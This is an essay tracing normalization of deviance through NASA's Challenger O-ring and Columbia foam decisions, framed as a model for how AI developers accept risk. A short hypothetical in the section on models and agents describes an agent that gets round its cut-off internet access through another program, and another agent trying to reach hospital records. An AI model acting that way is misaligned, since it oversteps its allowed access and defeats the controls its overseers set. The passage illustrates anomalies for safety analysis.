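# Normalization of Deviance from Challenger and Columbia as a Model for AI Risk Acceptance

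## The two shuttle accidents and the idea of normalized deviance

Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which an organization comes to accept departures from its own expected performance as normal because nothing terrible has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 with a fault its engineers had known about for years. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to a different fault with a similar history. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence now face the same kind of decision. Their systems sometimes behave in ways nobody intended, usually without harm, and each time somebody has to decide what the behavior means and whether to continue.

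### The vehicle and the two accidents

The orbiter, a winged craft about the size of a small airliner, carried the shuttle's crew to orbit and back. At launch it was attached to the external tank, which held liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen for the orbiter's engines. Two solid rocket boosters on the sides of the tank provided about 85 percent of the thrust, by the figures in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), and fell away after two minutes.

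Morton Thiokol, the contractor for the booster motors, shipped them from Utah in segments, and crews at Kennedy Space Center in Florida stacked the segments upright. At each joint, a steel lip on the upper segment slid into a slot on the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick and long enough to circle the whole booster, closed the remaining gap, with the second as a backup. The rings depended on pressure from the motor to seal properly. When the propellant lit, gas pushed on a layer of putty inside the joint, the putty compressed the air in front of it, and the air drove the first ring into the gap. Ideally this happened within about 200 milliseconds, because the same pressure also widened the gap by flexing the joint. If a ring moved too late, combustion gas could blow past it and burn the rubber away.

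Challenger lifted off on 28 January 1986 at an air temperature of 36 degrees Fahrenheit, 15 degrees colder than any earlier launch. The evening before, Thiokol engineers had advised against launching below 53 degrees. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that a squeezed O-ring recovers its shape five times as readily at 75 degrees as at 30 degrees. In the right booster's lowest Florida-assembled joint, the metal parts fitted so closely that they pressed the ring against all the walls of its groove. Warm rubber would have sprung back as the gap opened. The cold ring probably stayed flat, leaving no space for gas to get behind it and push it into place. Smoke came out of the joint less than a second after ignition, and a flame appeared near the joint at about 58 seconds. The leak breached the external tank, and the vehicle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff,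 killing all seven people aboard. The commission blamed a faulty joint design that was too sensitive to several conditions, including temperature, the dimensions of the parts and reuse.

The Columbia accident began with the insulation on the external tank. The propellants were cold enough (minus 423 degrees for the hydrogen) to coat the bare metal with ice, so the manufacturer covered the tank in roughly an inch of foam. Workers shaped thicker ramps of foam by hand over the bipod, the fitting that held the orbiter to the tank near its nose. During ascent, pieces of foam came loose, some the size of a briefcase, and could hit the orbiter's heat protection. Engineers had designed that protection to withstand heat but hardly at all to withstand impacts; in places, even a lightly pressed thumbnail leaves a mark. Along the front edges of the wings, panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a molded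 graphite cloth, had to shield the aluminum wing behind them from air at up to 3,000 degrees during reentry.

On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after Columbia's launch, a large piece of foam broke off the left bipod ramp and hit the front edge of the left wing. The foam was so light that the rushing air slowed it almost at once, and the orbiter ran into it at about 545 miles per hour, according to the *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* (2003). Nobody noticed the strike until staff reviewed the launch film the next day, and the 16-day mission went on as planned. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated air entered through the hole the foam had made and melted the aluminum inside the wing. The orbiter went out of control and broke up over Texas, killing its crew of seven.

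### Defining normalization of deviance

Both faults had turned up on earlier flights, and NASA had looked at each one and kept flying. Vaughan's idea explains how capable people come to do that. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) describes a sequence that the booster engineers went through repeatedly. A booster would come back with damage that the design had not predicted. The engineers first treated the damage as a heightened risk. Then they ran tests and calculations, found what looked like a local cause, fixed it, satisfied themselves that the joint could tolerate the problem, and recommended flying. Several flights without damage might follow.

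Each accepted case also changed how the engineers judged the next one. They used a moving baseline, comparing each new anomaly with the worst one the boosters had already survived instead of with the original standard of an undamaged seal. Because the damage grew in small steps, no single flight gave them a strong reason to reconsider whether it was acceptable.

Vaughan's explanation also includes what she calls the culture of production, the shared assumptions that make schedule, cost and efficiency part of what counts as good work. NASA adopted these assumptions with the shuttle, which it had sold to Congress as a reusable "space bus" that would largely pay for itself. Under those assumptions, an engineer who found a seemingly sound reason to avoid a long halt for tests was doing the job well.

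The word "deviance" is easy to misread. In Vaughan's account, it refers first to hardware, specifically O-rings that did not perform as predicted. Popular summaries tend to apply it to people instead. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, for instance, describes normalization of deviance as a process by which departures from safety protocols become ingrained, which makes it sound like a habit of breaking rules.

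Vaughan chose to study Challenger because the commission's findings seemed to describe managers who violated NASA procedures to keep to a schedule. In the archives she concluded that the supposed violations were, as she told Times Higher Education, "completely consistent with NASA rules." The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary*, however, lists among that accident's causes an informal chain of command that worked outside the organization's rules. Normalization can occur alongside rule-breaking but does not require it, and an audit that only checks whether staff followed procedure will miss normalization that stays within the rules.

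Normalized deviance differs from a conscious gamble, in which someone knows that the odds of disaster are serious and goes ahead for the sake of the gain. Vaughan calls the theory that managers behave this way the "amoral calculator" model. One of its standard examples is the Ford Pinto, for which company documents set the cost of a redesign against the quantified loss of life in accidents. On her account, nobody at NASA made that trade over the boosters. People there felt cost and schedule pressure, but they thought the joint would hold. Even on the eve of the launch, she writes, all but one of the contractor's engineers left the discussion expecting further damage to the boosters but no catastrophe. The journalist Jerry Useem, in a passage reprinted in the University of Chicago Press' *The Normalization of Deviance*, likewise writes that insiders not only acted as if nothing was wrong but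 believed it. Beliefs are harder to establish from documents than actions, so this part of the account needs more support than an archive alone can give.

Carelessness also fits the record poorly. The booster group backed its recommendations with tests and numbers, and people from outside the group challenged the analysis in formal reviews. Vaughan argues that this diligence backfired, because engineers who had followed every procedure took that as assurance that their conclusion was right. If she is right, the usual remedies are weak. A replacement engineer with the same evidence, baseline and schedule will probably reach the same judgment, and the threat of punishment does little to change the behavior of people who think they are doing their jobs properly.

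The term is hard to apply before an accident. Anyone who operates a new kind of machine will find that some surprises are harmless, and it is right to accept those. From the outside, this learning looks just like normalization. The most useful test is probably whether people accepted the surprise because they could explain it. Vaughan writes that the booster engineers understood that the joints were working but not why they worked as they did. The Columbia investigators similarly complained that NASA relied on past success instead of testing to find out why its systems were not meeting their requirements.

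### How NASA decided what an anomaly meant

An anomaly is system behavior that the design or specification did not predict or allow. A disposition is the official decision on what an anomaly means and what the organization will do about it. When NASA formally listed a problem as an "In-Flight Anomaly", the responsible office had to resolve it before the next launch or show that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew.

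NASA could label a hazard an accepted risk. The term generally means a hazard that an organization has formally acknowledged and decided to live with, but NASA's definition, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reprinted, also required the threat to be known and understood, impossible to eliminate completely, and unlikely to recur. A milder label, "no safety-of-flight issue", was for a known and understood threat that posed no danger to the crew or vehicle. In practice, NASA applied these labels loosely. After a piece of ramp foam about 26 inches long came off during a 1992 flight, one NASA office closed the matter as an accepted flight risk while another closed it as not a safety issue. The foam loss did not fit NASA's definition of accepted risk well, since foam had come off many times before.

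Dispositions fed into the Flight Readiness Review, NASA's tiered series of meetings that certified a shuttle as safe to launch. The Presidential Commission described four levels:

- At Level IV, contractors certified in writing that their parts of the vehicle were ready.
- At Level III, NASA project managers at the space centers reviewed those certifications.
- At Level II, the shuttle program manager in Houston did the same for the program as a whole.
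- At Level I, about two weeks before launch, NASA's Associate Administrator for Space Flight chaired the final review.

Another meeting one day before launch dealt with unfinished items, new anomalies and the weather.

The reviews were adversarial, and people outside the project groups were assigned to find flaws. But they could only challenge the analysis a project group gave them, and they had an enormous amount of paperwork to read on every other part of the vehicle. Vaughan uses the term structural secrecy for the way division of labor and hierarchy hide the seriousness of a problem from those who oversee it, without anyone concealing it. *System Effects* concludes that the Flight Readiness Review ended up ratifying the decision to fly with both faults. The commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in the readiness paperwork for Challenger's last flight.

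### Models, agents and the lone developer

In AI, a model is a computer program that has learned its behavior from large amounts of data. Because developers shape that behavior through training instead of writing it line by line, they cannot fully predict what a model will do. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Before releasing a model, developers run evaluations, sets of prepared tasks that measure what the model can do and whether it behaves as intended.

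Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair faulty software and cuts off its internet access. The agent finds that another program on the same machine still has a connection and uses it to download a file. The repair works and nothing breaks, but the event is still an anomaly because the agent bypassed a restriction it was supposed to respect. The developer now has to choose a disposition, which could be to retrain the model, close the loophole, add monitoring, or note the event as minor and release the model anyway. If the agent had been trying to get into a hospital's records and only a password had stopped it, the event would be a near miss, meaning one that could have caused a disaster but didn't because of luck or a remaining safeguard.

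The tenth event of this kind will probably alarm the staff less than the first did. That could be because they have worked out why it happens, or because they have got used to it.

A lone developer is a single company or state project that builds artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can) with no rival near its level. No developer is in that position today. People often blame haste in AI on competition, so a developer with no competitors might have time to stop and investigate each anomaly. It might not use that time, however, because rivals are only one source of pressure to keep going.

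The evidence on this from NASA includes the archives, participants' testimony, two official investigations, and a comparison of the agency before and after its reforms. Statistics can show how much a run of safe flights proves, and experiments can show how people judge near misses. For AI, there are incident reports and the developers' safety frameworks, which are published rules on which model capabilities or behaviors require which safeguards. The NASA evidence is detailed but concerns a different technology, and the AI evidence comes from companies that have rivals, so any conclusion about a lone developer has to be inferred from cases that each differ from it in some important way.

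## Vaughan's reconstruction of the O-ring decisions

Vaughan was already comparing corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence when she took up the Challenger case, as she recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (2004). She wanted to add an organization that broke rules but did not seek profit, and the Presidential Commission's summary volume seemed to describe one.

Vaughan picked the three most controversial violations that the commission had alleged and checked each against NASA's written procedures. She found that none was a violation, and in the thirteenth month of the project she gave up on misconduct as the explanation. She then asked what the decisions had meant to the people who made them, and traced nearly a decade of choices about the booster joints, starting in 1977.

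### Reading an organization from its paperwork

Vaughan calls her method historical ethnography. Ethnographers usually learn a group's culture by spending time among its members, but Vaughan tried to learn NASA's culture from documents its staff wrote before the accident.

Vaughan had unusually rich material because the commission had the power to demand every NASA document on the boosters and later deposited its evidence in the National Archives, where more than 122,000 pages were available. She also had about 2,500 pages of hearing testimony and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 percent of the people interviewed never testified before the commission. She conducted her own interviews too, but waited until 1992 to interview the five key NASA managers. By then she knew the technology and the files well enough to ask questions the commission had not.

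In earlier work, Vaughan had sorted interviews by topic. For the O-ring decisions, she went in chronological order and compared what people later said about each decision with what they had written or signed at the time. This gives some protection against hindsight because it considers each instance of damage alongside what the engineers knew when they saw it. The commission that investigated the accident had only three months and relied on staff investigators to choose topics and witnesses. By Vaughan's count, 15 working engineers took part in the teleconference on the eve of the launch, and the commission heard only the seven who had opposed launching.

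Vaughan's method was most clearly useful for interpreting NASA's vocabulary. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, expressed astonishment at the words "acceptable risk" in the booster charts and compared the flights to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words in charts for other parts of the shuttle, and then found the reason in a 1981 NASA document, "The Acceptable Risk Process". NASA regarded the shuttle as experimental and expected some risk to remain whatever engineers did, so before each launch the engineers had to determine whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The phrase meant that they had carried out the required analysis. The analysis could still be poor, and Feynman objected largely to the reasoning.

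### The joint before it flew

Vaughan found that the booster decisions followed a five-step sequence. Engineers noticed a signal of potential danger, the project officially acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, the project officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. A slow version of this sequence began with the 1977 tests.

That year Thiokol filled a motor case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a burning motor. The engineers expected the metal parts of each joint to bend toward each other and squeeze the O-rings. Instead, the parts bent apart by as much as 0.052 inches, according to testimony in the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Engineers called this movement joint rotation. The second O-ring, the backup, was especially vulnerable and could lose contact with the metal altogether.

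Thiokol doubted that the movement would cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA, took it more seriously. In October 1977 one of them, Leon Ray, recommended redesigning the joint.

Vaughan accuses the commission of misreporting Ray. She writes that it had him calling the design unacceptable, when his memo called "no change" unacceptable and listed several ways to fix the problem. She is right about the memo, but the commission's chapter on the joint's history quotes the "no change" wording. The commission also found that Ray drafted a January 1979 memo, signed by his branch chief, that called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable." His early objections were stronger than her account suggests, even if he later helped to carry out some of the fixes.

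NASA settled for larger O-rings and thicker shims, the metal strips that tightened the joint. A review committee found the motor's certification satisfactory in September 1980. Two months later NASA classified the joint as "Criticality 1R", meaning that its failure could destroy the vehicle but that it had a backup. In the same entry, NASA staff wrote that they could not verify the backup once the motor had passed about 40 percent of its maximum pressure. The shuttle first flew in April 1981. At this point nobody expected hot gas to touch the rings at all, and this was the original standard for judging later decisions.

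### Erosion becomes acceptable, 1981 to 1984

On the second shuttle flight, on 12 November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring, the first of the two in each joint, to a depth of 0.053 inches. The damage was in a field joint, a type that crews assembled at Kennedy Space Center. The joint's temperature was a mild 70 degrees Fahrenheit.

This episode fits Vaughan's sequence poorly because the official acknowledgement never came. The Presidential Commission found no discussion of the erosion in the readiness reviews for the next flight, and Marshall did not enter the erosion in its problem-tracking system. Thiokol did investigate, and suspected that holes in the joint's putty had focused the hot gas into a jet. The next shuttle flew in March 1982.

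Before Challenger, the deepest erosion in the field joints occurred early in the shuttle program. This complicates the idea that the damage worsened slightly with each flight. After that early peak, damage became more frequent and took new forms, and engineers accepted a growing list of problems.

In 1982 further tests persuaded Marshall's managers that joint rotation could disable the backup ring, and on 17 December they reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, meaning that it had no backup. NASA required the shuttle's systems to survive a single failure, so the joint now needed a waiver, a formal exception to the rule. Headquarters approved it on 28 March 1983, and the next shuttle flew a week later. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, told the commission that people considered the booster "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program." Several managers still believed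 that the second ring would work unless the parts fitted together unusually badly, and they usually argued as if the joint had a backup.

Erosion returned on 3 February 1984, with 0.040 inches in a field joint and 0.039 inches in a nozzle joint, where the motor case meets the exhaust nozzle. All five steps took place this time. Thiokol filed a problem report and Marshall opened a tracking record. In the review, Thiokol presented a calculation that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion had still sealed at about three times the motor's pressure. Marshall therefore recorded that the problem was no constraint on future launches, headquarters agreed to accept "the possibility of some O-ring erosion", and the next shuttle flew on 6 April.

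This was probably the largest change in the standard. Engineers had started with the rule that gas should never touch the ring, and they now had a number for how much of the ring could burn away. The number came from analysis and testing, which is Vaughan's main reply to the Russian roulette comparison. But it left a margin of only about 5 percent between the worst predicted damage and the damage the test had shown a ring could tolerate. It also applied only to rings that had already sealed, and nobody had calculated what would happen to a ring that failed to seal.

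Headquarters asked Marshall for a formal review of the joints, but it classed the request as outside the readiness process, so flights did not have to wait for an answer. The final reply came in August 1985.

Meanwhile, the engineers had a plausible cause for the erosion. After assembling a joint, crews checked it for leaks by pumping in air, and for the February 1984 flight NASA had raised the standard test pressure in the field joints to 200 pounds per square inch. The stronger test blew more holes in the putty, and the holes let hot gas reach the rings. Only one field joint had shown a problem on the first nine flights, but after the change over half of the missions had field joint problems. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, and Brian Russell of Thiokol both told the commission that they knew about the connection. NASA kept the higher pressure to make sure that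 the joints really passed the test, and some erosion then seemed an acceptable side effect of a useful check.

On 30 August 1984 a nozzle ring eroded by 0.046 inches, and inspectors found a little soot behind it. This was the first case of blow-by, in which hot gas gets past a ring before it seals. In the reviews that September, Mulloy called the erosion "allowable". The rings on the next two flights were undamaged.

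### The cold launch and the failed seal, 1985

The flight of 24 January 1985 was the coldest so far, with the O-rings at 53 degrees. Two field joints had both blow-by and erosion, which was up to 0.038 inches deep. In one joint, soot had blackened the grease behind the primary ring along nearly a third of the ring's circumference. Heat had reached the secondary ring for the first time.

Mulloy acknowledged the signal within a week in an urgent message demanding a full history of O-ring damage for the next readiness review. Thiokol produced its most detailed analysis yet and for the first time named temperature as a factor. Its engineers wrote that low temperature had "enhanced probability of blow-by" and that the same could happen on the next flight. They still concluded that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable."

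Part of their reasoning was that the second ring would hold, although the joint had been officially classified two years earlier as having no backup. Mulloy took an 18-page briefing to Marshall's shuttle projects office. For the top-level review on 21 February, the briefing was cut to one page, which did not mention temperature. The next shuttle flew on 12 April.

Thiokol followed up with bench tests of how well the rubber sprang back when the metal moved away from it. A booster joint had to seal in a fraction of a second. In the tests, the ring kept contact with the metal at 100 degrees, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75 degrees, and at 50 degrees had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

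The worst O-ring damage before Challenger happened on a warm flight. On 29 April 1985, with the joint at 75 degrees, the primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, more than half its thickness. The secondary ring held but lost 0.032 inches. Engineers had no readings from the joints in flight and could inspect them only after taking the boosters apart, so Thiokol did not find this damage until 25 June, eight days after another shuttle had flown.

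Marshall responded by placing a launch constraint on the boosters. The review on 1 July traced the failure to the nozzle joint's leak check, which crews had run at only 100 pounds per square inch. At that pressure, putty could hide a ring that could not seal. The remedy was to raise the pressure to 200 pounds, as in the field joints. On 2 July Mulloy presented the problem to the top-level review as "closed" and gave the first rationale for accepting erosion of a secondary ring. The next shuttle flew on 29 July.

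The explanation was reasonable, but the damage still exceeded Thiokol's estimate of the maximum possible erosion, which the company had by then lowered to 0.070 inches. The Presidential Commission found that nobody at the top-level review had pointed out how large the excess was. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the analysis for the field joints should have been suspect as well. He answered that the field joints already had the stronger leak check.

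Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The commissioners thought he was ignoring a rule. Vaughan replies that a launch constraint at NASA ensured an extra review rather than halting flights, and that a waiver was a signed record of that review.

Vaughan has a good case that nobody simply ignored the constraint, since Mulloy did discuss the damage in later reviews. It is less clear that he followed every rule. Under a 1980 Marshall letter, a constraint lasted until engineers resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight, and by mid-1985 they expected some erosion on most flights. NASA also required project managers to report constraints to the program manager in Houston, but this one was not reported. The commission found no mention of it or its waivers in any readiness briefing.

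In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Russell wrote the request to close the O-ring problem while his colleagues were still working on a fix. When the commission's chairman asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 somebody entered the problem in Marshall's system as closed. Mulloy called this an error, since he had rejected the request. Because of the entry, the constraint did not come up as an open item for Challenger.

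The shift in the standard is easiest to see in the wording of the reviews. The table lists every flight before Challenger that had measurable erosion, using figures from the commission's report and its appendix on the readiness reviews.

| Launch | Joint temperature (°F) | Deepest erosion (inches) | Treatment in the readiness reviews that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Nov 1981 | 70 | 0.053, field joint | Not discussed |
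| 3 Feb 1984 | 57 | 0.040, field joint | "Acceptable" |
| 6 Apr 1984 | 63 | 0.034, nozzle joint | Discussed at a lower level, not at the top |
| 30 Aug 1984 | 70 | 0.046, nozzle joint | "Allowable" |
| 24 Jan 1985 | 53 | 0.038, field joint | "Acceptable risk" |
| 12 Apr 1985 | 67 | 0.068, nozzle joint | Not discussed |
| 29 Apr 1985 | 75 | 0.171, nozzle joint | "Closed" |
| 17 Jun 1985 | 70 | 0.023, nozzle joint | Not discussed |
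| 27 Aug 1985 | 76 | 0.064, nozzle joint | "Within experience base" |
| 30 Oct 1985 | 75 | 0.075, nozzle joint | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 26 Nov 1985 | 76 | 0.039, nozzle joint | "No 61-B flight anomalies" (61-B was the flight's number) |
| 12 Jan 1986 | 58 | 0.011, nozzle joint | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" |

In early 1984 reviewers still compared the damage with a calculated limit. By late 1985 they were comparing it with earlier damage. Taken literally, "within experience base" meant no worse than the worst case so far, and since April the worst case had been a ring that failed completely. In the last two rows the damage had stopped counting as an anomaly, at least in the top-level reviews. (For the January 1986 flight, the top-level review took place only three days after launch, and the boosters had not been available for inspection at the reviews leading up to it.)

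### Mixed, weak and routine signals

Vaughan argues that the engineers never saw the O-ring erosion on twelve of 24 flights as a set, although from the outside it looks like an obvious warning. They dealt with each case separately, while preparing for a launch and handling dozens of other anomalies, and the damage appeared in a pattern that made it easy to discount.

Some of the signals were mixed. A flight would come back with damage, the engineers would change something, and the next flights would come back without damage. After the blow-by of August 1984, two flights in a row came back undamaged, and Thiokol noted this in the reviews.

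Other signals were weak because the circumstances behind them seemed unlikely to recur. Thiokol told Marshall that the January 1985 flight had followed the worst temperature change in Florida's history. If so, there was little point in designing for it. The seal failure in April 1985 likewise seemed due to a leak check that NASA had since replaced.

By the second half of 1985, the signals had become routine. Nearly every flight showed erosion or heat damage within familiar limits, so engineers took the damage as evidence that the joint was behaving as they expected.

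Vaughan thinks written warnings lost their force in a similar way. On 31 July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialized in the seals, warned his vice president that a field joint failure would be a catastrophe. Vaughan points out that "catastrophe" was an official category for the effects of a part's failure, and that more than 700 shuttle parts fell into the same category as the boosters. When NASA people wanted to alarm each other, they talked about having "a bad day".

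This may explain why readers did not react, but it does not explain what Boisjoly meant. At least a few people inside the work group did not find the signals weak. Boisjoly wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight and the launch pad with it, which is not routine technical language. In October another Thiokol manager, Robert Ebeling, opened a report on the repair team's slow progress with the word "HELP!"

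### The three parts of the explanation

Mixed, weak and routine signals made the damage easy to misread. Vaughan adds three factors to explain why so many people misread it the same way for years, and she considers them sufficient only in combination.

She calls the first the production of culture. The people who worked on the joints came to share a belief that the risk was acceptable. An early decision to fly with erosion set a numerical limit, the flight's safe return seemed to confirm the limit, and the limit became a precedent for the next decision. According to Vaughan, managers and engineers made these judgments together, and the engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had written the risk assessments that justified earlier launches.

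This finding is strong evidence against the story that reckless managers ignored their engineers for years. But the agreement was not complete. Ebeling testified that by the end of 1985 he thought Thiokol should ship no more motors until the joint was fixed, but that the people he had told were "not the right people".

The culture of production explains why the belief survived as the damage accumulated. Vaughan traces this culture to budget decisions by the White House and Congress and to the engineering profession. Engineers learn to expect tight budgets, deadlines and compromise, and to respect a chain of command. The booster project's chief engineer told her that "you've got to have obviously a strong reason to go in and redesign something," since a redesign takes money and time. A manager on the project recalled spending far more of each day on the boosters' parachutes than on the joints.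 If a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank, whereas at the joints "we were just eroding O-rings."

NASA still delayed launches despite this kind of pressure. Challenger's last flight had been postponed three times and the mission before it seven times. The booster engineers themselves had once caused a two-month delay. NASA also stopped flying to repair faults that clearly threatened the vehicle, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. The pressure had the most effect on problems like the O-rings, where the evidence was ambiguous and the shuttle seemed to tolerate the damage.

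Structural secrecy explains why nobody outside the group stepped in. At the lowest level of the readiness review, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. At the top, Vaughan writes, the same material filled two pages and took ten minutes, and most of the contradictory data was gone. Outside safety panels inspected only periodically and relied on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious. NASA's own safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority.

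The briefing that Marshall and Thiokol gave at headquarters on 19 August 1985 does not fit easily with this part of Vaughan's account. They described every known case of erosion, stated that the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joints was "most critical", and recommended that flights continue. The Presidential Commission judged that headquarters had heard enough to require a fix before the next launch. Vaughan would presumably answer that the history came with the project's own conclusion that it was safe to fly, and that headquarters had no independent analysis to set against it. That is plausible, but it would mean that the danger stayed hidden mostly because headquarters deferred to the project's judgment, not because the hierarchy had filtered out the facts.

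### The teleconference as conformity

Vaughan studied the launch decision last. She expected to find that it was a mistake, but with different causes from the earlier decisions. When she put together the accounts of all 34 participants, she saw that the same three factors had shaped the response to a new anomaly, the unprecedented cold.

On 27 January 1986 forecasters predicted about 26 degrees for the next morning's launch. The main call began at about 8:45 that evening and linked Thiokol's plant in Utah with Marshall in Alabama and Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Thiokol's engineers went through their charts. Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, then presented the conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings colder than 53 degrees, the lowest temperature on any previous flight.

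The NASA side challenged this as it would have challenged any other engineering claim. Somebody pointed out that blow-by had also occurred on a flight at 75 degrees the previous October. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he could not. He had photographs showing that the soot from the January 1985 flight was much blacker and more widespread, and he had the bench tests on cold rubber. Mulloy could counter with two tests at 30 degrees in which a ring appeared to seal in time, though not in an actual joint. Nobody compared damage with temperature across all the flights, including the undamaged ones.

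Thiokol's past recommendations also weakened its case. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of Vaughan's work by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, reports that the engineers argued from the same data they had used to support earlier launches. Boisjoly testified that he had taken his main chart, word for word, from the August briefing at headquarters, where the recommendation had been to keep flying.

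Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing to invent one the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's position but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol then asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes.

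During the break, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol executive present, said the matter needed a management decision and told Lund to put on his management hat. The managers found reassurance in tests in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

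Vaughan sees people conforming to the norms of their culture, whereas the commission saw managers overruling engineers. Marshall's staff insisted on numbers, as they did in every readiness review. Thiokol's engineers had a strong suspicion but no measurement to confirm it, and by the standards they shared with Marshall, a suspicion was not proof. Because the data were inconclusive, Thiokol's managers made the decision, and the engineers accepted that managers had the right to. Mulloy did not report the dispute to the program manager in Houston because he regarded it as a booster problem that the booster project had resolved. Several of the engineers, however, remembered NASA reversing the usual burden of proof that night.

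Structural secrecy operated within the call itself. Participants in Alabama and Florida could not hear the discussion in Utah during the break, so they did not know that engineers there still objected. William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that he would have opposed the launch if he had known how many Thiokol engineers were against it. The Presidential Commission found that no safety officer took part because nobody had thought to invite one.

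The norm of engineering proof largely explains why a correct warning was rejected, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the case for launching failed the same standard. No shuttle had flown below 53 degrees, and the coldest full motor test that Mulloy could name had taken place at 40. Neither side had the numbers to prove its case, so the participants fell back on their default, which, after years of flying with damaged rings, was to launch.

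### How much one case can support

Vaughan's study is strongest on the order in which decisions were made. Few organizations leave a record that lets an outsider follow one fault through nearly a decade of decisions, with the numbers and wording used each time. Vaughan also sent the manuscript to her interviewees at NASA and Thiokol, which gave them a chance to correct her. By her account, they raised only minor factual points, except for Boisjoly, who told her, "You make us sound like puppets."

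The others' approval of Vaughan's account calls for some caution. She had replaced an official story of misconduct with one in which they had made an honest mistake, so they had good reason to prefer hers.

A larger difficulty is that Vaughan chose the case because it ended in disaster. NASA's engineers accepted known risks on many parts of the shuttle. If they treated anomalies on those parts the same way, the process usually ended harmlessly. A study of the booster joints alone cannot show how often it ends in an accident. That would require equally detailed histories of parts that never failed.

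Hindsight also affected which decisions Vaughan studied. She criticizes the commission for pulling only the booster charts from the files, and she corrected one important misreading by comparing them with other charts. But the long chronology she then reconstructed also covered the boosters, which she would have had little reason to single out in 1985, before the accident. Reading the documents in order protects against judging each decision by its outcome but doesn't remove this selection bias.

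Vaughan has looked for evidence beyond Challenger. Vaughan (2024) describes her later book on air traffic control as her "negative case", a study of a system that mostly gets things right. The comparison is useful, but air traffic control differs from a shuttle program in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference matters. In 1996, seven years before the loss of Columbia, she also predicted another accident because NASA's budget pressures had returned. The prediction counts in her favor, although anyone who thought the shuttle was dangerous would also have expected another accident.

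A single case also cannot separate the three factors, because the work group's belief, the pressure to produce and the filtering of information were all present at NASA throughout these years. Nobody can tell from the booster files alone whether the same engineers would have stopped to redesign the joint if they had had a generous budget and no launch schedule.

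## What the participants said, and rival explanations of the Challenger launch

Two explanations of the Challenger launch differ on what the people involved believed, which NASA's files cannot settle. One is that years of accepting O-ring damage had left them unable to see the danger. The other is that some of them saw it clearly and their superiors overruled them.

Testimony is the main evidence about the launch decision, and almost the only evidence of what happened in Utah while Thiokol was off the line. But the witnesses spoke after seven people had died, and most had a reputation or an employer to protect. Two Marshall managers, Judson Lovingood and Stanley Reinartz, gave different accounts of a short preliminary call they had with Thiokol on the evening before the launch. Lovingood told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that Thiokol seemed to want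 a delay, while Reinartz said he had heard only questions that needed looking into. Testimony deserves the most weight when a document from before the accident supports it, or when it hurts the person giving it.

### Boisjoly and McDonald

Documents support the account of Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's seal specialist. In his memo of 31 July 1985, he told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, that the company had "mistakenly accepted" a policy of flying "without fear of failure" while it looked for a fix. The failure of a nozzle seal in April had changed his view. He wrote that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held.

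The memo is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone working on the joint had stopped seeing the danger. But Boisjoly asked for a team to work on the problem, not for a halt to flights. He later explained that he had been willing to keep flying because bench tests showed that the ring could stay in contact with the metal for the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. He called this his "comfort basis" for launching in conditions the shuttle had already experienced. Cold threatened that margin because it stiffened the ring, which made the joint harder to seal. His objection on the night before the launch was therefore consistent with his earlier acceptance, since he had tolerated the risk within a known range of temperatures and refused to extend that range.

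Boisjoly described the break in the teleconference as a defeat. His colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs of soot. Both men stopped when they realized nobody was listening. Boisjoly said no engineer ever spoke in favor of launching. He also testified that managers had the right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide for themselves, so he saw no point in doing more.

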